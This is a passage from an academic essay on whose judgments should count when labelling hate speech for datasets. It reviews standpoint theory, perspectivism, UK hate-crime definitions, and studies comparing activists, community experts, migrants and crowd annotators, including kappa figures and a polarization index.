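Cercas Curry and colleagues use standpoint theory to explain who makes such mistakes. Drawing on Harding, they write that annotators can largely be competent only within their own lived experience, "regardless of training", and they cite a finding by Larimore and colleagues that white annotators recognised anti-Black racism less well than Black annotators did. They put more weight on experience, and less on collective reflection, than Wylie does. The published version of their paper adds that belonging to the targeted group may not be enough, and advises projects to involve feminist scholars and activists. Neither point was in the preprint a few months earlier.

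They want forms with separate questions about offence and isms. For isms, they suggest asking whether the post refers to a stereotype about a group, and letting annotators say when they lack the experience to judge.

Separating hate from offence is sensible, because a reader can be offended by a swear word that has nothing to do with any group, or enjoy a sexist compliment. The stereotype test is less convincing. A post demanding that a certain people be driven out of the country may contain no stereotype, while a comedian who repeats a stereotype to ridicule it does refer to one. A United Nations definition that the paper quotes in a footnote covers attacks on people for who they are, so it handles the first case better.

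Cercas Curry and colleagues hold that isms are social norms, and that a statement's culture and period determine the correct answer. But they also want the women who object to the flower post to be able to overrule the majority. If most people in a culture find the post charming, those women would seem to be wrong by the culture's own norms. The two positions are compatible if they distinguish the existence of a stereotype, which a majority can spread without noticing, from the majority's opinion about whether it is sexist. Research can establish that the stereotype exists, but whether a mild expression of it should be called "sexist" is a further judgment that can't be settled by a catalogue of stereotypes.

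### What perspectivists mean by a valid label

This criticism is aimed at perspectivism, the research programme that keeps differing labels as valid perspectives instead of reducing them to one truth. In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) distinguish a weak version, which gathers many judgments but may still combine them into one label, from a strong version, which keeps them all through training or testing. They regard every real judgment as falling somewhere between fully objective and fully subjective, because people's opinions are shaped by a shared language and culture, and every measurement depends partly on its circumstances. They argue that keeping the disagreement helps models handle borderline cases and prevents the majority's opinion from being treated as fact.

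Researchers still hold this position. *Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (2026), a study of content moderation, treats each annotation as a valid expression of one person's perspective rather than an error. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) defines subjectivity as the existence of several valid ground truths and distinguishes it from mistakes caused by inattention or misread guidelines.

A "valid" label can mean one that accurately reports what the annotator thinks or one that judges the post correctly. Publishing each annotator's labels doesn't endorse them, just as a pollster who reports that a third of a country distrusts immigrants doesn't endorse that distrust. Cercas Curry and colleagues need such datasets themselves to give more weight to an experienced minority. Their criticism applies more strongly to a model that uses the labels to judge posts. If the model learns that the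 flower post is 40 per cent sexist, an annotator who shares the stereotype has lowered the score by as much as one who recognised it has raised it.

Disagreement alone can't show that a question is subjective. Basile and colleagues cite a kappa of only 0.25 for grading ovarian cancer slides, but few people would call a tumour's grade a matter of opinion. The researchers list separating subjectivity from error as an open problem.

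*The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, which shares an author with *Subjective Isms?*, brings the two sides closer together. It argues that perspectivists should state which disagreements they will accept. An annotator might reasonably label a painting of a bird "painting" or "bird", but not "cat", and somebody has to decide which labels are unacceptable for hate speech too. The paper also counts lived experience as expertise, and describes a range of projects from "democratic" ones, in which everyone's view counts equally, to "expert-driven" ones. A perspectivist can therefore keep every label but give some more weight than others.

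### Datasets that record many beliefs or encode one

Röttger and colleagues think that dataset makers should choose between two aims. A descriptive dataset records annotators' many different beliefs, which is what someone studying public attitudes needs. A company enforcing its own content policy needs a prescriptive dataset, which encodes one belief in guidelines that annotators apply whatever they personally think. They argue that most existing datasets serve neither purpose, because their makers left it unclear whether annotators should follow a rule or their own opinion.

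To show the difference, they randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and gave every group the same 200 tweets. The last column gives Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators.

| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
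| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Annotators given a short definition disagreed about as often as those asked for their feelings, and there was no systematic difference between the two groups in which tweets caused disagreement. Detailed guidelines, by contrast, largely replaced personal judgment with a common rule.

That is good evidence that people can apply a rule consistently, but not that the rule is good. Guidelines that listed compliments about women's delicacy as harmless might have produced the same agreement. The experiment also doesn't refute the claim that guidelines can't replace lived experience, since 20 annotators who agree may all have missed the same thing.

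The choice of aim also changes where a group can have influence. In a prescriptive project, disagreement means that an annotator has misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines need work, so women who object to the flower post will have little effect unless women helped to write the rules. A descriptive project preserves their objection, but it needs many annotators to represent a population. Röttger and colleagues mention one study that collected ratings from 641 people for only 15 posts. *Subjective Isms?* fits neither approach neatly. It calls for a single standard but relies on annotators' experience to apply it, because it expresses doubt that guidelines can do so.

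### Three readings of "this post is hateful"

Whether amplification makes labels better depends on what "hateful" means.

| Reading | What "this post is hateful" means | What amplifying the target group does | What could show the group to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The post has a feature that some people detect better than others | Corrects errors, if the group detects the feature better | Evidence that doesn't come from the group's own labels |
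| Response | The target group would respond to the post in a certain way | Makes the label right by definition | Poor conditions for responding; under good conditions, nothing |
| Opinion | The speaker disapproves of the post | Makes a political choice about whose disapproval counts | A false belief behind the disapproval, or inconsistency |

*Subjective Isms?* takes the detection reading, but treats the fact being detected as a social one. On this reading, the group can be wrong. For example, its members might take the 88 at the end of a username for a neo-Nazi code when the man was born in 1988, and his other posts would help to settle the matter. The reading works well for coded insults but less well for the flower post, where people disagree about what counts as sexist.

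On the response reading, hatefulness is "response-dependent", a term the philosopher Mark Johnston introduced in 1989. Colour is the usual example. On one account, a thing is red if and only if it would look red to people with normal eyesight in daylight. The question goes back to Plato's *Euthyphro*, in which Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. Similarly, a target group might object to a post because it is hateful, or the post might be hateful because the group would object. If it is hateful because the group would object, an outsider's label is only a guess at how the group would respond.

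Individual members can still mislabel a post. An annotator who skims a thread may take a quotation for the author's own opinion, just as a tomato may look brown under a street lamp. Crispin Wright has stressed that a definition of this kind must spell out the right conditions for responding. If the conditions are just "whatever it takes to judge correctly", the definition is empty, because it would be true of any property, including shape. For annotation, the conditions might be that members see the whole thread, know the language well and have enough time. A project could then check a doubtful label by showing the annotator the post again with its context.

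Deciding which response should count is harder. If offence were enough, criticism of a religion would be hateful whenever its believers resented it. John McDowell and David Wiggins, writing about value in general, asked which responses a thing merits, rather than only those it gets. Their approach allows a group to be mistaken, so its labels are no longer right by definition, and someone has to judge what response a post merits.

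People also get used to being demeaned. If most women grew up with compliments about their fragility and came to like them, the flower post would no longer be sexist on the simplest version of the response reading. A defender could appeal to how women would respond after thinking together about such compliments. This is close to the achievement thesis, and it raises Bright's worry about who decides that the thinking has succeeded.

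The view that hate speech is a matter of opinion resembles A. J. Ayer's 1936 view that moral statements express feelings and are neither true nor false. A group can then be wrong only about the facts behind its attitude, for example if its members object to a post about a football club because they mistakenly think the post is about them. Giving the group's judgments more weight becomes a political choice, though there may be good reasons for it, such as the harm its members bear.

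Someone who thinks hate speech is a matter of opinion can still think some opinions are better than others. Simon Blackburn, who works in the same tradition as Ayer, argues that people who don't believe in independent moral facts can still call an attitude mistaken, because in doing so they are making a moral judgment of their own. They can therefore refuse to count a racist's label. Cercas Curry and colleagues point to the danger of putting racist and anti-racist judgments on a par. That danger comes from weighting the labels equally, and denying that there is a single truth doesn't require anyone to do that.

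None of the readings suits every question that annotators face. Whether a post contains a coded slur is a question of detection, whether it would frighten the people it describes depends on how they respond, and whether to remove it is a policy decision. A form that asks only "is this hateful?" mixes these questions together, and the wording affects the answers. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* describes an experiment in which people were less willing to say that an outfit broke a dress code than that it had the features the code forbade. A filter that removed every post in which annotators found forbidden features would probably be stricter than those annotators would want.

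### Recording a racist incident and proving one

British police have faced a similar question. In 1993 a group of white youths murdered Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager, in London. Sir William Macpherson's inquiry into the failed police investigation reported in 1999 and proposed defining an incident as racist if the victim "or any other person" perceives it to be. According to *Racist incidents*, a study of how the police and other agencies record such cases, the inquiry wanted a definition that didn't depend on a police officer's interpretation, and the police and government adopted it for recording incidents.

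The definition looks like the response reading, but it counts anyone's perception, not just the target group's. It makes more sense as a rule for handling reports than as a theory of racism. Someone who thinks racism is a plain fact could support the definition because police officers often fail to recognise racism.

The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which brings most prosecutions in England and Wales, uses both a subjective definition of hate crime, based on the victim's perception, and an objective one, based on evidence. Before it updated its *Racist and Religious Hate Crime* guidance in May 2026, the CPS told prosecutors to flag a case if anyone had perceived racial or religious hostility, and not to remove the flag merely because the evidence was too weak to support a heavier sentence. To obtain that sentence, they had to prove in court that the offender had shown such hostility or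 been motivated by it.

The victim's account still matters as evidence. Under the CPS's *Hate Crime* guidance of 2026, prosecutors can charge a public order offence on the victim's account alone if it is reliable and covers every element of the offence. An annotator's explanation could carry similar weight if it set out how a post breaks the rule.

Conversely, racial hostility can be proved even when the victim is not upset by it. In *R v Woods* (2002), a man racially abused a doorman who had refused to let him in. The doorman testified that he was "not bothered" by such comments, but the court still found the offence racially aggravated. By the same reasoning, a target-group annotator who is not bothered by a slur has not shown that the post is harmless.

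### Flagging and removing posts

A platform could copy this split. One objection from a member of the target group would be enough to have the objection recorded and the post sent for review, but removal would require a reviewer to find that the post breaks a written rule. Similarly, Cercas Curry and colleagues hope that marginalised communities can name discrimination without also deciding what everyone else may read. The split is reasonable in principle because a wrong flag takes some of a reviewer's time, while a missing one may mean that nobody looks at the post again.

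However, few people witness an incident in the street, while thousands may read a post. If each reader independently has one chance in a thousand of wrongly flagging a harmless post, a post with 1,000 readers has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one flag. If half the readers were women and only their flags counted, the chance would still be 39 per cent. The problem is smaller in a dataset with five annotators, but if each wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless posts, about 23 per cent of harmless posts will get at least one flag.

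The police have also had trouble with too many records. In March 2026 UK ministers announced in *Government response to non-crime hate incidents final report* that they would scrap the system for recording hostility that falls short of a crime, because officers were spending time on everyday rows and online insults. Under the proposals in the College of Policing's *Major reforms for police hate incident recording* (2026), specially trained staff would first assess whether each report gives the police a reason to act, so a victim's perception would no longer guarantee a record. Staff would not have to decide whether the incident was racist, although their opinion about that might well influence the assessment. A platform could similarly sort its flags by how severe a post seems and how many people it is likely to reach.

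Removal raises the opposite problem, because a reviewer who doesn't see what is wrong with the flower post will reject the flag, just as the majority outvoted the two women. Courts can catch some of these mistakes through public definitions, argument from both sides and appeals, but a moderator working through a queue has much less help. Members of the target group need to help write the removal rules or review the posts, or the people who missed the problem will decide again at the later stage.

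A developer can also undo the split between flags and removal decisions by training an automatic filter on the flags and letting it remove posts. This treats every flag as a decision to remove the post, without a reviewer checking it. It would be safer to store the two as separate labels. Developers could then use the flags to choose which posts people review, and train any filter that removes posts by itself on the reviewed decisions.

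## Activists and crowd workers label the same tweets

A platform that asks a particular group to write its rules or review its flags needs some evidence that the group reads posts differently from other people, and better. Waseem (2016) made an early comparison between activists and crowd workers in *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?* Feminist and anti-racism activists labelled 6,909 tweets as racist, sexist, both or neither. Workers on CrowdFlower, a website that paid people for small online tasks, then labelled the same tweets. Akhtar and colleagues later reused the data in their work on divided annotators.

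| | Racist | Sexist | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activists | 1.41% | 13.08% | 0.70% | 84.19% |
| Crowd, majority vote | 5.80% | 19.00% | 1.50% | 71.94% |
| Crowd, unanimous tweets only | 0.69% | 14.02% | 0.11% | 85.15% |

The activists flagged about 15 per cent of the tweets as hateful, and a majority of the crowd workers flagged about 26 per cent. This will surprise anyone who expects informed annotators to notice more hatred.

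The activists worked from a written list of tests that Waseem and Dirk Hovy had drawn up for an earlier dataset, and a tweet that failed any test counted as hateful. Waseem does not mention giving the list to the crowd, so some of the difference may come from the instructions. Waseem also treated the activists as a single annotator to protect their privacy, so nobody can tell how often they disagreed.

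Besides flagging fewer tweets than the crowd, the activists must have flagged some that the crowd did not, or disagreed with it about whether a tweet was racist or sexist. If the crowd had flagged everything the activists flagged, with the same label, plus other tweets, kappa would have been about 0.65 given these percentages. The actual kappa between the activists and the crowd's majority was 0.34.

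Kappa rose to 0.70 where the crowd was unanimous. Waseem suggested that activists could concentrate on the tweets that divide the crowd, which would spare them much unpleasant reading. But unanimous tweets are probably the easier ones, so agreement on them is weak evidence of agreement on the rest. Activists would also never see the disguised insults that every crowd worker misses.

### Why the higher F1 is weak evidence

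Waseem trained simple classifiers on each set of labels, using features such as short runs of letters, clusters of related words and the length of the tweet. With the best features for each set, the F1 score was 91.19 out of 100 on the activists' labels and 83.88 on the crowd's. Waseem concluded that systems trained on expert labels outperform those trained on amateur ones.

However, the activist-trained model was tested on activists' labels, and the crowd-trained model on the crowd's. The scores therefore measure how predictable each set of labels was, which doesn't show whether the labels were good. For example, a model could easily learn to predict the labels of an annotator who called every tweet containing the word "women" sexist, even though many of those labels would be wrong.

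The activists could also skip any tweet they felt unsure about, which made it easier for them to label consistently. Waseem left the skipped tweets out of the crowd's batch, so both groups labelled the same tweets, but the crowd workers had to give an answer even when they were guessing.

Another problem is that most of the apparent advantage of the activists' labels could come from the activists having put more tweets in "neither", the largest class and so the easiest to guess. The study's baseline reached an F1 of 77.77 on the activists' labels and 70.84 on the crowd's, exactly the scores of a program that labels every tweet "neither". Such a program has learned nothing about hate speech, yet it scores 6.93 points higher on the activists' labels. The gap between the two trained models is only slightly wider, at 7.31 points.

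This comparison is a little unfair to the activist-trained model, which had less room to improve. It closed about 60 per cent of the gap between its baseline and a perfect score, while the crowd-trained model closed about 45 per cent. The activists' labels seem to have been easier to learn, but the skip option alone might explain that. Waseem warned that some features produced a high F1 even when the model identified no tweets in the smaller classes, and recommended a measure that penalises such failures.

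The results on Waseem and Hovy's earlier dataset were less encouraging. When the systems only had to separate hateful tweets from harmless ones, the new system scored 70.05 and the earlier one 69.94. When they also had to tell racism from sexism, the new system scored 53.43 and the earlier one 73.89.

The two datasets had 2,876 tweets in common, and on these the mean agreement (kappa) between the new annotators and the old labels was only 0.14. Most disagreements were over tweets labelled hateful in the earlier dataset but not by the new annotators. The figure is uncertain because only 96 of the shared tweets were labelled hateful in the earlier dataset. Waseem and Hovy had labelled that dataset themselves, and one other person had reviewed the tweets they marked as hateful. Waseem suspected that personal bias had affected the labels. If so, the researchers were biased despite knowing the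 subject well and having written the tests themselves.

Poor transfer is common in this field, not just with activists' labels. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) found that scores on popular datasets fell sharply under more realistic conditions. A classifier can learn patterns specific to one collection of tweets and perform poorly on another.

### Was it knowledge, politics or identity?

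Waseem chose the activists for their theoretical and practical knowledge of hate speech, and did not report their race or gender. The activists come closer to meeting the achievement thesis's requirement of reflection and resistance than a demographic sample would. But they also differ from crowd workers in their politics and in how much they care about the job, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these differences from the effect of their knowledge.

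A later study of misogyny suggests that annotators' political views are worth taking into account. In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023) asked 109 crowd workers to label 30 tweets each, and compared their answers with labels from a research team that included a legal expert on discrimination. In the first round, the workers only chose whether or not each tweet was hate speech. Men agreed with the research team on 65.1 per cent of tweets and women on 63.1 per cent, which was not a statistically significant difference. Left-leaning workers agreed with the team on 70.3 per cent, right-leaning workers on 62.6 per cent and those in the centre on 57.5 per cent.

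The left-leaning workers also flagged fewer tweets, 28.9 per cent against 41.5 per cent for the right-leaning ones. This resembles the difference between Waseem's activists and the crowd. Women flagged significantly more tweets than men, 42.4 per cent against 31.4 per cent, but the difference was no longer significant in a second round, when the workers also had to name the kind of hate speech. Workers who scored higher on benevolent sexism, the belief that women are precious and need protecting, tended to flag more tweets and to agree less with the experts. Someone who thinks women need protecting may object to any rough language aimed at them, but might well enjoy the post comparing women to flowers.

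"Accuracy" in this study means agreement with one team of experts, so left-leaning workers may have done well partly because they shared the team's outlook. Hettiachchi and colleagues say that expert labels are not the same as the truth. Gender affected how much the workers flagged in the first round, but it poorly predicted whether they agreed with the experts.

### Group membership without a test of knowledge

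*Reconsidering Annotator Disagreement about Racist Language* (Larimore, Kennedy and colleagues, 2021) tested whether annotators' race affects how they rate tweets about Black Americans. It collected ratings of 5,188 tweets from 291 students and crowd workers, with at least five ratings per tweet. Because the sample was small, it compared white annotators with everyone else, putting Black, Asian and Latino annotators in one group. Cercas Curry and colleagues cite it for a contrast between white and Black annotators, which this design cannot support.

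The annotators rated each tweet's racial sentiment on a seven-point scale from −3 (negative) to +3 (positive). White annotators' ratings were only 0.071 of a point higher on average, but the gap varied with the tweet's topic, significantly so for seven of the twelve topics. White annotators gave an average of 2.0 to a tweet about a meeting over the police detention of a Black man who was cleaning outside his own home, while the other annotators gave it 0.4. Larimore and colleagues chose this example from the tweets with the greatest disagreement.

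Annotators who weren't white sometimes judged a tweet more favourably than white annotators did. They gave a white author's tweet about trying to fight white supremacy an average of 2, while white annotators gave it 0. They also agreed less with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha (read in the same way as kappa) of 0.34, compared with 0.44 among white annotators. Combining several groups may explain some of this, although *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) criticises such comparisons for also obscuring differences within a community.

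Larimore and colleagues proposed giving more weight to the labels of people whom a form of racism affects most. Their results support paying attention to who labels tweets about police brutality. They don't show that the extra weight would make labels more accurate, because the study had no independent standard to check the ratings against and never trained a model on weighted labels. The small average difference also suggests that using the same weights for every tweet would achieve little, since most of the disagreement is about a few topics.

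*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) examined group membership more directly. It used 828 American crowd workers and collected six ratings of each post, three from members of the group the post mentioned and three from outsiders. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5 per cent of posts. Outsiders gave higher toxicity ratings than members to posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, but lower ratings to posts about Asian people. Members can therefore differ from outsiders even when they were not selected for activism or expertise, and the direction of the difference depends on the group. But because the study treats members' ratings as the standard, it cannot show whether members understood the posts better. The posts were also machine-written, and people may respond differently to abuse that someone actually sent.

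Other recent results suggest that group membership is a weak and uneven guide to how people label. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) analysed sexism labels and found that men and women labelled alike on the whole. Differences between tweets accounted for 92 per cent of the variation, which left 8 per cent for demographics and unexplained error together. But the odds that a Black annotator would call a tweet sexist were 5.5 times those for a white annotator. If a white annotator had a 20 per cent chance of calling a tweet sexist, a Black annotator would have a chance of about 58 per cent. For annotators from Africa, the odds were only 0.06 times those of the comparison group, which is a reason not to treat race as a single kind of experience.

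*Who and What?* (2026) found no single annotator characteristic that reliably predicted ratings in either of two datasets. Most of the reliable predictors were features of the language, but combinations of annotator characteristics could still matter. Among conservatives, older people gave lower offensiveness ratings than younger people, and the reverse was true among liberals. A study of age alone would have averaged out these differences.

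### What the neighbours knew

The strongest case for local knowledge comes from Chicago. *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations* (Patton, Blandfort and colleagues, 2019) examines 1,851 tweets with images from accounts connected with Gakirah Barnes, a 17-year-old gang member who died in 2014. The aim was to build a system to detect signs of aggression and grief among young people involved with gangs.

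A local violence prevention organisation found the researchers two African American annotators, a young man from the community and a woman who did outreach work. The researchers did not tell these two what counted as aggression because they wanted to learn that from the annotators. The other two annotators were social work students, one African American and one white. The students received training in the area's history and gang rivalries, spent a week observing Twitter accounts and practised on 100 posts.

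| Annotator | Tweets labelled as aggression |
|---|---|
| Student 1 | 2.9% |
| Student 2 | 4.8% |
| Community expert 1 | 13.4% |
| Community expert 2 | 20.3% |

Here the community experts, who had more knowledge, flagged several times as much as the students, the opposite of what happened in Waseem's study. In about 95 per cent of the cases where the two pairs disagreed about aggression, the experts were the ones who had seen it.

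Interviews revealed some of the reasons. The experts knew that "throwing up" a gang's hand sign shows allegiance, while "throwing down" the sign shows disrespect. The pairs disagreed about aggression on 19 per cent of all tweets, but on about 42 per cent of those with a hand gesture in the picture. Gestures caused no extra disagreement between the students, who had both missed their significance. Majority vote fails when annotators share a blind spot like this, and Patton and colleagues point out that hiring more people like the students would probably not have exposed it.

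Expertise changed what the annotators considered significant, so the experts flagged one label more often than the students did and, in some cases, another less often. For example, when a picture contained a joint and the pairs disagreed about whether the tweet was about substance use, the students nearly always said that it was.

Race alone cannot explain the difference between the groups, because one of the students was African American and neither student labelled more than 4.8 per cent of tweets as aggression. But two people in each group are too few to show how much of the difference came from living in the neighbourhood, outreach work or individual temperament. The community experts disagreed with each other about aggression on 13.4 per cent of tweets, compared with 5.7 per cent for the students. The experts also said in interviews that they had sometimes selected the wrong label by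 accident.

Recognising a gesture also doesn't settle how readily an annotator should call a tweet aggressive. Patton and colleagues suggest that the experts may have erred on the side of flagging because a missed threat could lead to the death of someone they knew. The students may have hesitated for fear of reinforcing a stereotype about young Black people. Both concerns are reasonable, since police and courts also read social media. The paper cites the arrest of over 100 young Black men in New York after misreadings of gestures on Facebook. Some of them had no part in the crime under investigation. The researchers did not check which flagged tweets preceded any violence, so their study can show that the experts understood details the students missed, but not that their rate of 20.3 per cent was better than the students' 4.8.

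### Prompting people to use their experience

If group membership is only a rough guide to what people know, perhaps the task should help them draw on that knowledge. Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) tried this in *Activating the Annotator* with 104 crowd workers, who each rated ten of thirty deliberately ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender. Half the workers had direct experience of the relevant issue, for example as migrants. Some workers from each half first read about a public dispute and discussed it with a chatbot, which asked about their own lives. A language model then turned their answers into a short first-person story that they could consult while labelling.

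Having the relevant experience made no significant difference to the harm ratings (*p* = 0.61), though it made the posts feel more personally relevant. The conversation did raise the ratings, to an average of 3.12 out of 5, compared with 2.78 among people who had not had it. It also changed the reasons people gave. In a sample of 240 explanations, the proportion that appealed to the annotator's own position rose from 20.8 to 50.8 per cent, while the proportion that relied only on the literal wording fell from 40.8 to 12.5 per cent.

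This fits the idea that experience has to be worked through before it affects a judgment, but it falls far short of confirming the achievement thesis, since five exchanges with a chatbot are not collective resistance to oppression. The conversation also had larger effects on people without the relevant experience, who often drew on other parts of their lives, such as class or where they grew up. It also lowered agreement among the annotators, with Krippendorff's alpha falling from an already very low 0.111 to 0.066. The average rating of posts about gender hardly changed, because people changed their ratings in opposite directions.

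Munir and colleagues regard the greater disagreement as a success, since they wanted to bring out different readings. It would be a drawback for a company that needs a consistent rule. The experiment has no independent measure of accuracy, and the researchers acknowledge that participants may have rated posts as more harmful because they sensed they were expected to. The posts were written to be as divisive as possible, so the effect on ordinary posts is probably smaller.

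### Choosing annotators by both criteria

Some dataset makers already recruit annotators from civil society, although the question is not settled. *BiaSWE* (2025), a Swedish dataset on misogyny, used four women and three men from research and civil society, who also helped revise the definition they would apply. *ALTO* (2026), which covers online abuse of women in African and Levantine languages, required both group membership and a connection to relevant work, so its annotators were women from the regions concerned who belonged to civil society organisations or worked for them as consultants. Each language had two annotators, and a third woman with experience researching gendered disinformation resolved their disagreements.

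Requiring both is sensible when a project needs good labels soon, but the project then can't tell which requirement helped. It also narrows the pool of annotators, and *Counting on Consensus* (2026) warns that experts with similar backgrounds may agree closely while amplifying their shared biases.

A researcher could separate the effects of knowledge and group membership by giving the same posts to four panels: women who campaign against sexism, men who do, women who don't, and men who don't. All four panels would need the same instructions and the same right to skip posts, and the researcher should be able to check the meaning of at least some of the posts. Knowledge would be the better criterion if the two campaigning panels agreed with those checks more often than the other two, and membership would be better if the two panels of women did. Waseem's experiment included campaigners and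 crowd workers but had no record of their group membership, and none of the later studies described here had all four panels.

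## Migrants and locals label tweets about Brexit

In *Whose Opinions Matter?*, Akhtar, Basile and Patti (2021) asked three Muslim volunteers of immigrant background, who belonged to the target group, and three Western researchers to label the same 1,120 tweets about Brexit. They then trained a separate model on each group's labels, which lets readers trace a group's judgments from the annotators to the filter.

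Akhtar and colleagues started with about five million tweets posted with the hashtag #Brexit in late June 2016, around the referendum on leaving the European Union. They kept those containing an ethnic slur or words such as "immigrant", "Muslim" or "deport", and drew 1,120 of them at random. The Muslim volunteers were students and first- or second-generation immigrants from developing countries, and the Western researchers had experience of annotating language. Akhtar and colleagues call the two groups migrants and locals, although they don't say that the locals were British.

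All six annotators received the same briefing and guidelines. A tweet counted as hate speech if it targeted people for being migrants or Muslims and its writer meant to spread, incite or justify hatred or violence against them. The annotators also recorded whether each tweet was aggressive, whether it was offensive and whether it contained a stereotype.

### The 62 tweets that split the groups

On 62 tweets, or 5.5 per cent, the migrants all disagreed with the locals about hate speech, and in every case the migrants saw it and the locals did not. One of these tweets called a refugee a raping, murdering savage. Only 13 tweets struck all six annotators as hateful. The six gave the same answer on 69 per cent of the tweets, according to *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues, 2023), which released the data for a competition. They therefore all judged about 760 tweets not hateful.

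The migrants flagged nearly four times as many tweets as the locals. Akhtar's thesis, *Perspective-aware Models for Hate Speech Detection towards Vulnerable Communities*, which includes the same study, gives a rate of 20.5 per cent for the migrants and 5.8 per cent for two of the locals. The average for all six annotators implies a rate of about 4 per cent for the third local. Waseem's activists, by contrast, flagged fewer tweets than the crowd.

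The table shows agreement in kappa. The last column gives the lowest and highest values for pairs of one local and one migrant.

| Label | All six | Among locals | Among migrants | Between a local and a migrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.20 to 0.28 |
| Aggressiveness | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.17 to 0.34 |
| Offensiveness | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.24 to 0.38 |
| Stereotype | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.12 to 0.43 |

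Much of the low agreement on hate speech between locals and migrants arose because migrants flagged more tweets, not necessarily because the groups had different ideas of what hatred is. Even if a migrant had flagged every tweet that a local did, the many others the migrant flagged would have kept their kappa to about 0.36. The flagging rates and kappas imply that a typical migrant also flagged about three quarters of the tweets that a typical local flagged, while another local flagged fewer than half of them.

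The migrants may have recognised hatred that the locals missed, or both groups may have understood the tweets in the same way while the migrants applied a lower threshold for labelling them hateful. The guidelines can help to decide between these explanations because they define what counts as hateful, including tweets that associate an ethnic group with crime, present it as a threat to people's security or welfare, or accuse Muslims of planning an invasion. By that definition, the migrants seem to have been right about the tweet that mentions a savage refugee.

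The migrants also seem to have been right about "Boost UK exports, deport Anna Soubry", a joke about a Conservative politician. This time two locals labelled the tweet as hate speech and none of the three migrants did. Soubry was not a target under the guidelines, which covered only migrants and Muslims.

In other cases, the locals' labels may be more accurate. In one of the divisive tweets Akhtar lists, the writer repeats a racial slur that someone used against a shop cashier, in order to condemn it. Akhtar doesn't say in the thesis who flagged this tweet, but anyone who did misapplied the guidelines, since the writer did not mean to spread hatred. Someone who had not seen the labels could check all 62 tweets against the guidelines in an afternoon. Akhtar and colleagues looked for common topics in the disputed tweets but did not report such a check.

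The choice of tweets also limits the comparison. The researchers did not search for "racist" or "racism" because most tweets containing those words accused British people of racism or attacked Brexit voters. So few of the tweets targeted people like the locals, and the guidelines would not have counted such attacks as hate speech anyway. The locals, too, might have flagged more tweets if the abuse had been aimed at them.

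Cercas Curry and colleagues propose asking annotators about stereotypes separately from offence. In the Brexit tweets, asking about stereotypes divided the groups much less than asking about offence, but individuals still disagreed. On 50 tweets, all the migrants gave one answer about offensiveness and all the locals gave the other, and the migrants saw offence in 49 of these. For stereotypes this happened on only 12 tweets; the migrants saw a stereotype in seven and the locals in five. Yet overall agreement was lower for stereotypes than for any other label, and one local agreed with the migrants more than with the other locals.

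### The polarization index

Akhtar, Basile and Patti (2019) had already devised a polarization index to find tweets like the 62. It is high when the members of each group agree with one another but the two groups disagree.

The index starts from a measure of agreement, *a*, which uses the chi-squared statistic to compare the annotators' answers with an even split. If *n* annotators choose between yes and no, an even split would put *n*/2 on each side, and chi-squared works out as (yes − no)² / *n*. Dividing by the number of annotations gives

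*a* = *χ*² / *n* = ((yes − no) / *n*)²

This is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when the answers divide equally. The polarization index averages the agreement within the two groups, then multiplies the result by the disagreement among all the annotators together:

*P* = ½ (*a*<sub>locals</sub> + *a*<sub>migrants</sub>) × (1 − *a*<sub>all</sub>)

Suppose one of three locals and all three migrants call a tweet hateful, so the labels are {1,0,0} and {1,1,1}. Agreement among the locals is ((1 − 2) / 3)², or 0.11, and agreement among the migrants is 1. Four of the six annotators say yes and two say no, so overall agreement is ((4 − 2) / 6)², which is also 0.11. The index is ½ × 1.11 × 0.89, or about 0.49. If the labels are {0,0,0} and {1,1,1}, agreement is 1 within each group and 0 overall, so the index is ½ × 2 × 1 = 1.

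Akhtar and colleagues give the same results for these two examples, but the formula printed in their paper defines agreement as one minus chi-squared divided by the number of annotations. This must be a slip, because a unanimous group would then have an agreement of 0, and the index for {0,0,0} against {1,1,1} would be 0 instead of 1.

| Locals | Migrants | Agreement: locals | Agreement: migrants | Agreement: all six | Index |
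|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0,0,0 | 1,1,1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1,0,0 | 1,1,1 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| 0,0,0 | 1,0,0 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| 1,0,0 | 1,1,0 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 1,1,1 | 1,1,1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The index gives a 3–3 tie between the groups a score of 1, and a 3–3 tie that splits both groups a score of 0.11. It works less well when only one annotator dissents. If one migrant clicks the wrong button on a harmless tweet, the index is 0.31, so a high average can partly reflect carelessness. The index also doesn't show which group is more likely to call a tweet hateful. The Soubry tweet scores 0.49, the same as a tweet that all the migrants and one local call hateful.

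A researcher who doesn't know the annotators' backgrounds can try every way of dividing them into two groups and keep the division with the highest average index. The Brexit data can be used to test this method because the backgrounds are known. For hate speech, the division into migrants and locals had an average index of 0.14, and no other division exceeded 0.09. The 62 tweets contributed about 40 per cent of the 0.14.

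The result is limited evidence that background affected the labels, because six people can form two groups of three in only ten ways. If background had nothing to do with the labels, the division into migrants and locals would still come first one time in ten. The same division also came first for aggressiveness and offensiveness, but another scored slightly higher for stereotypes.

### A separate model for each group

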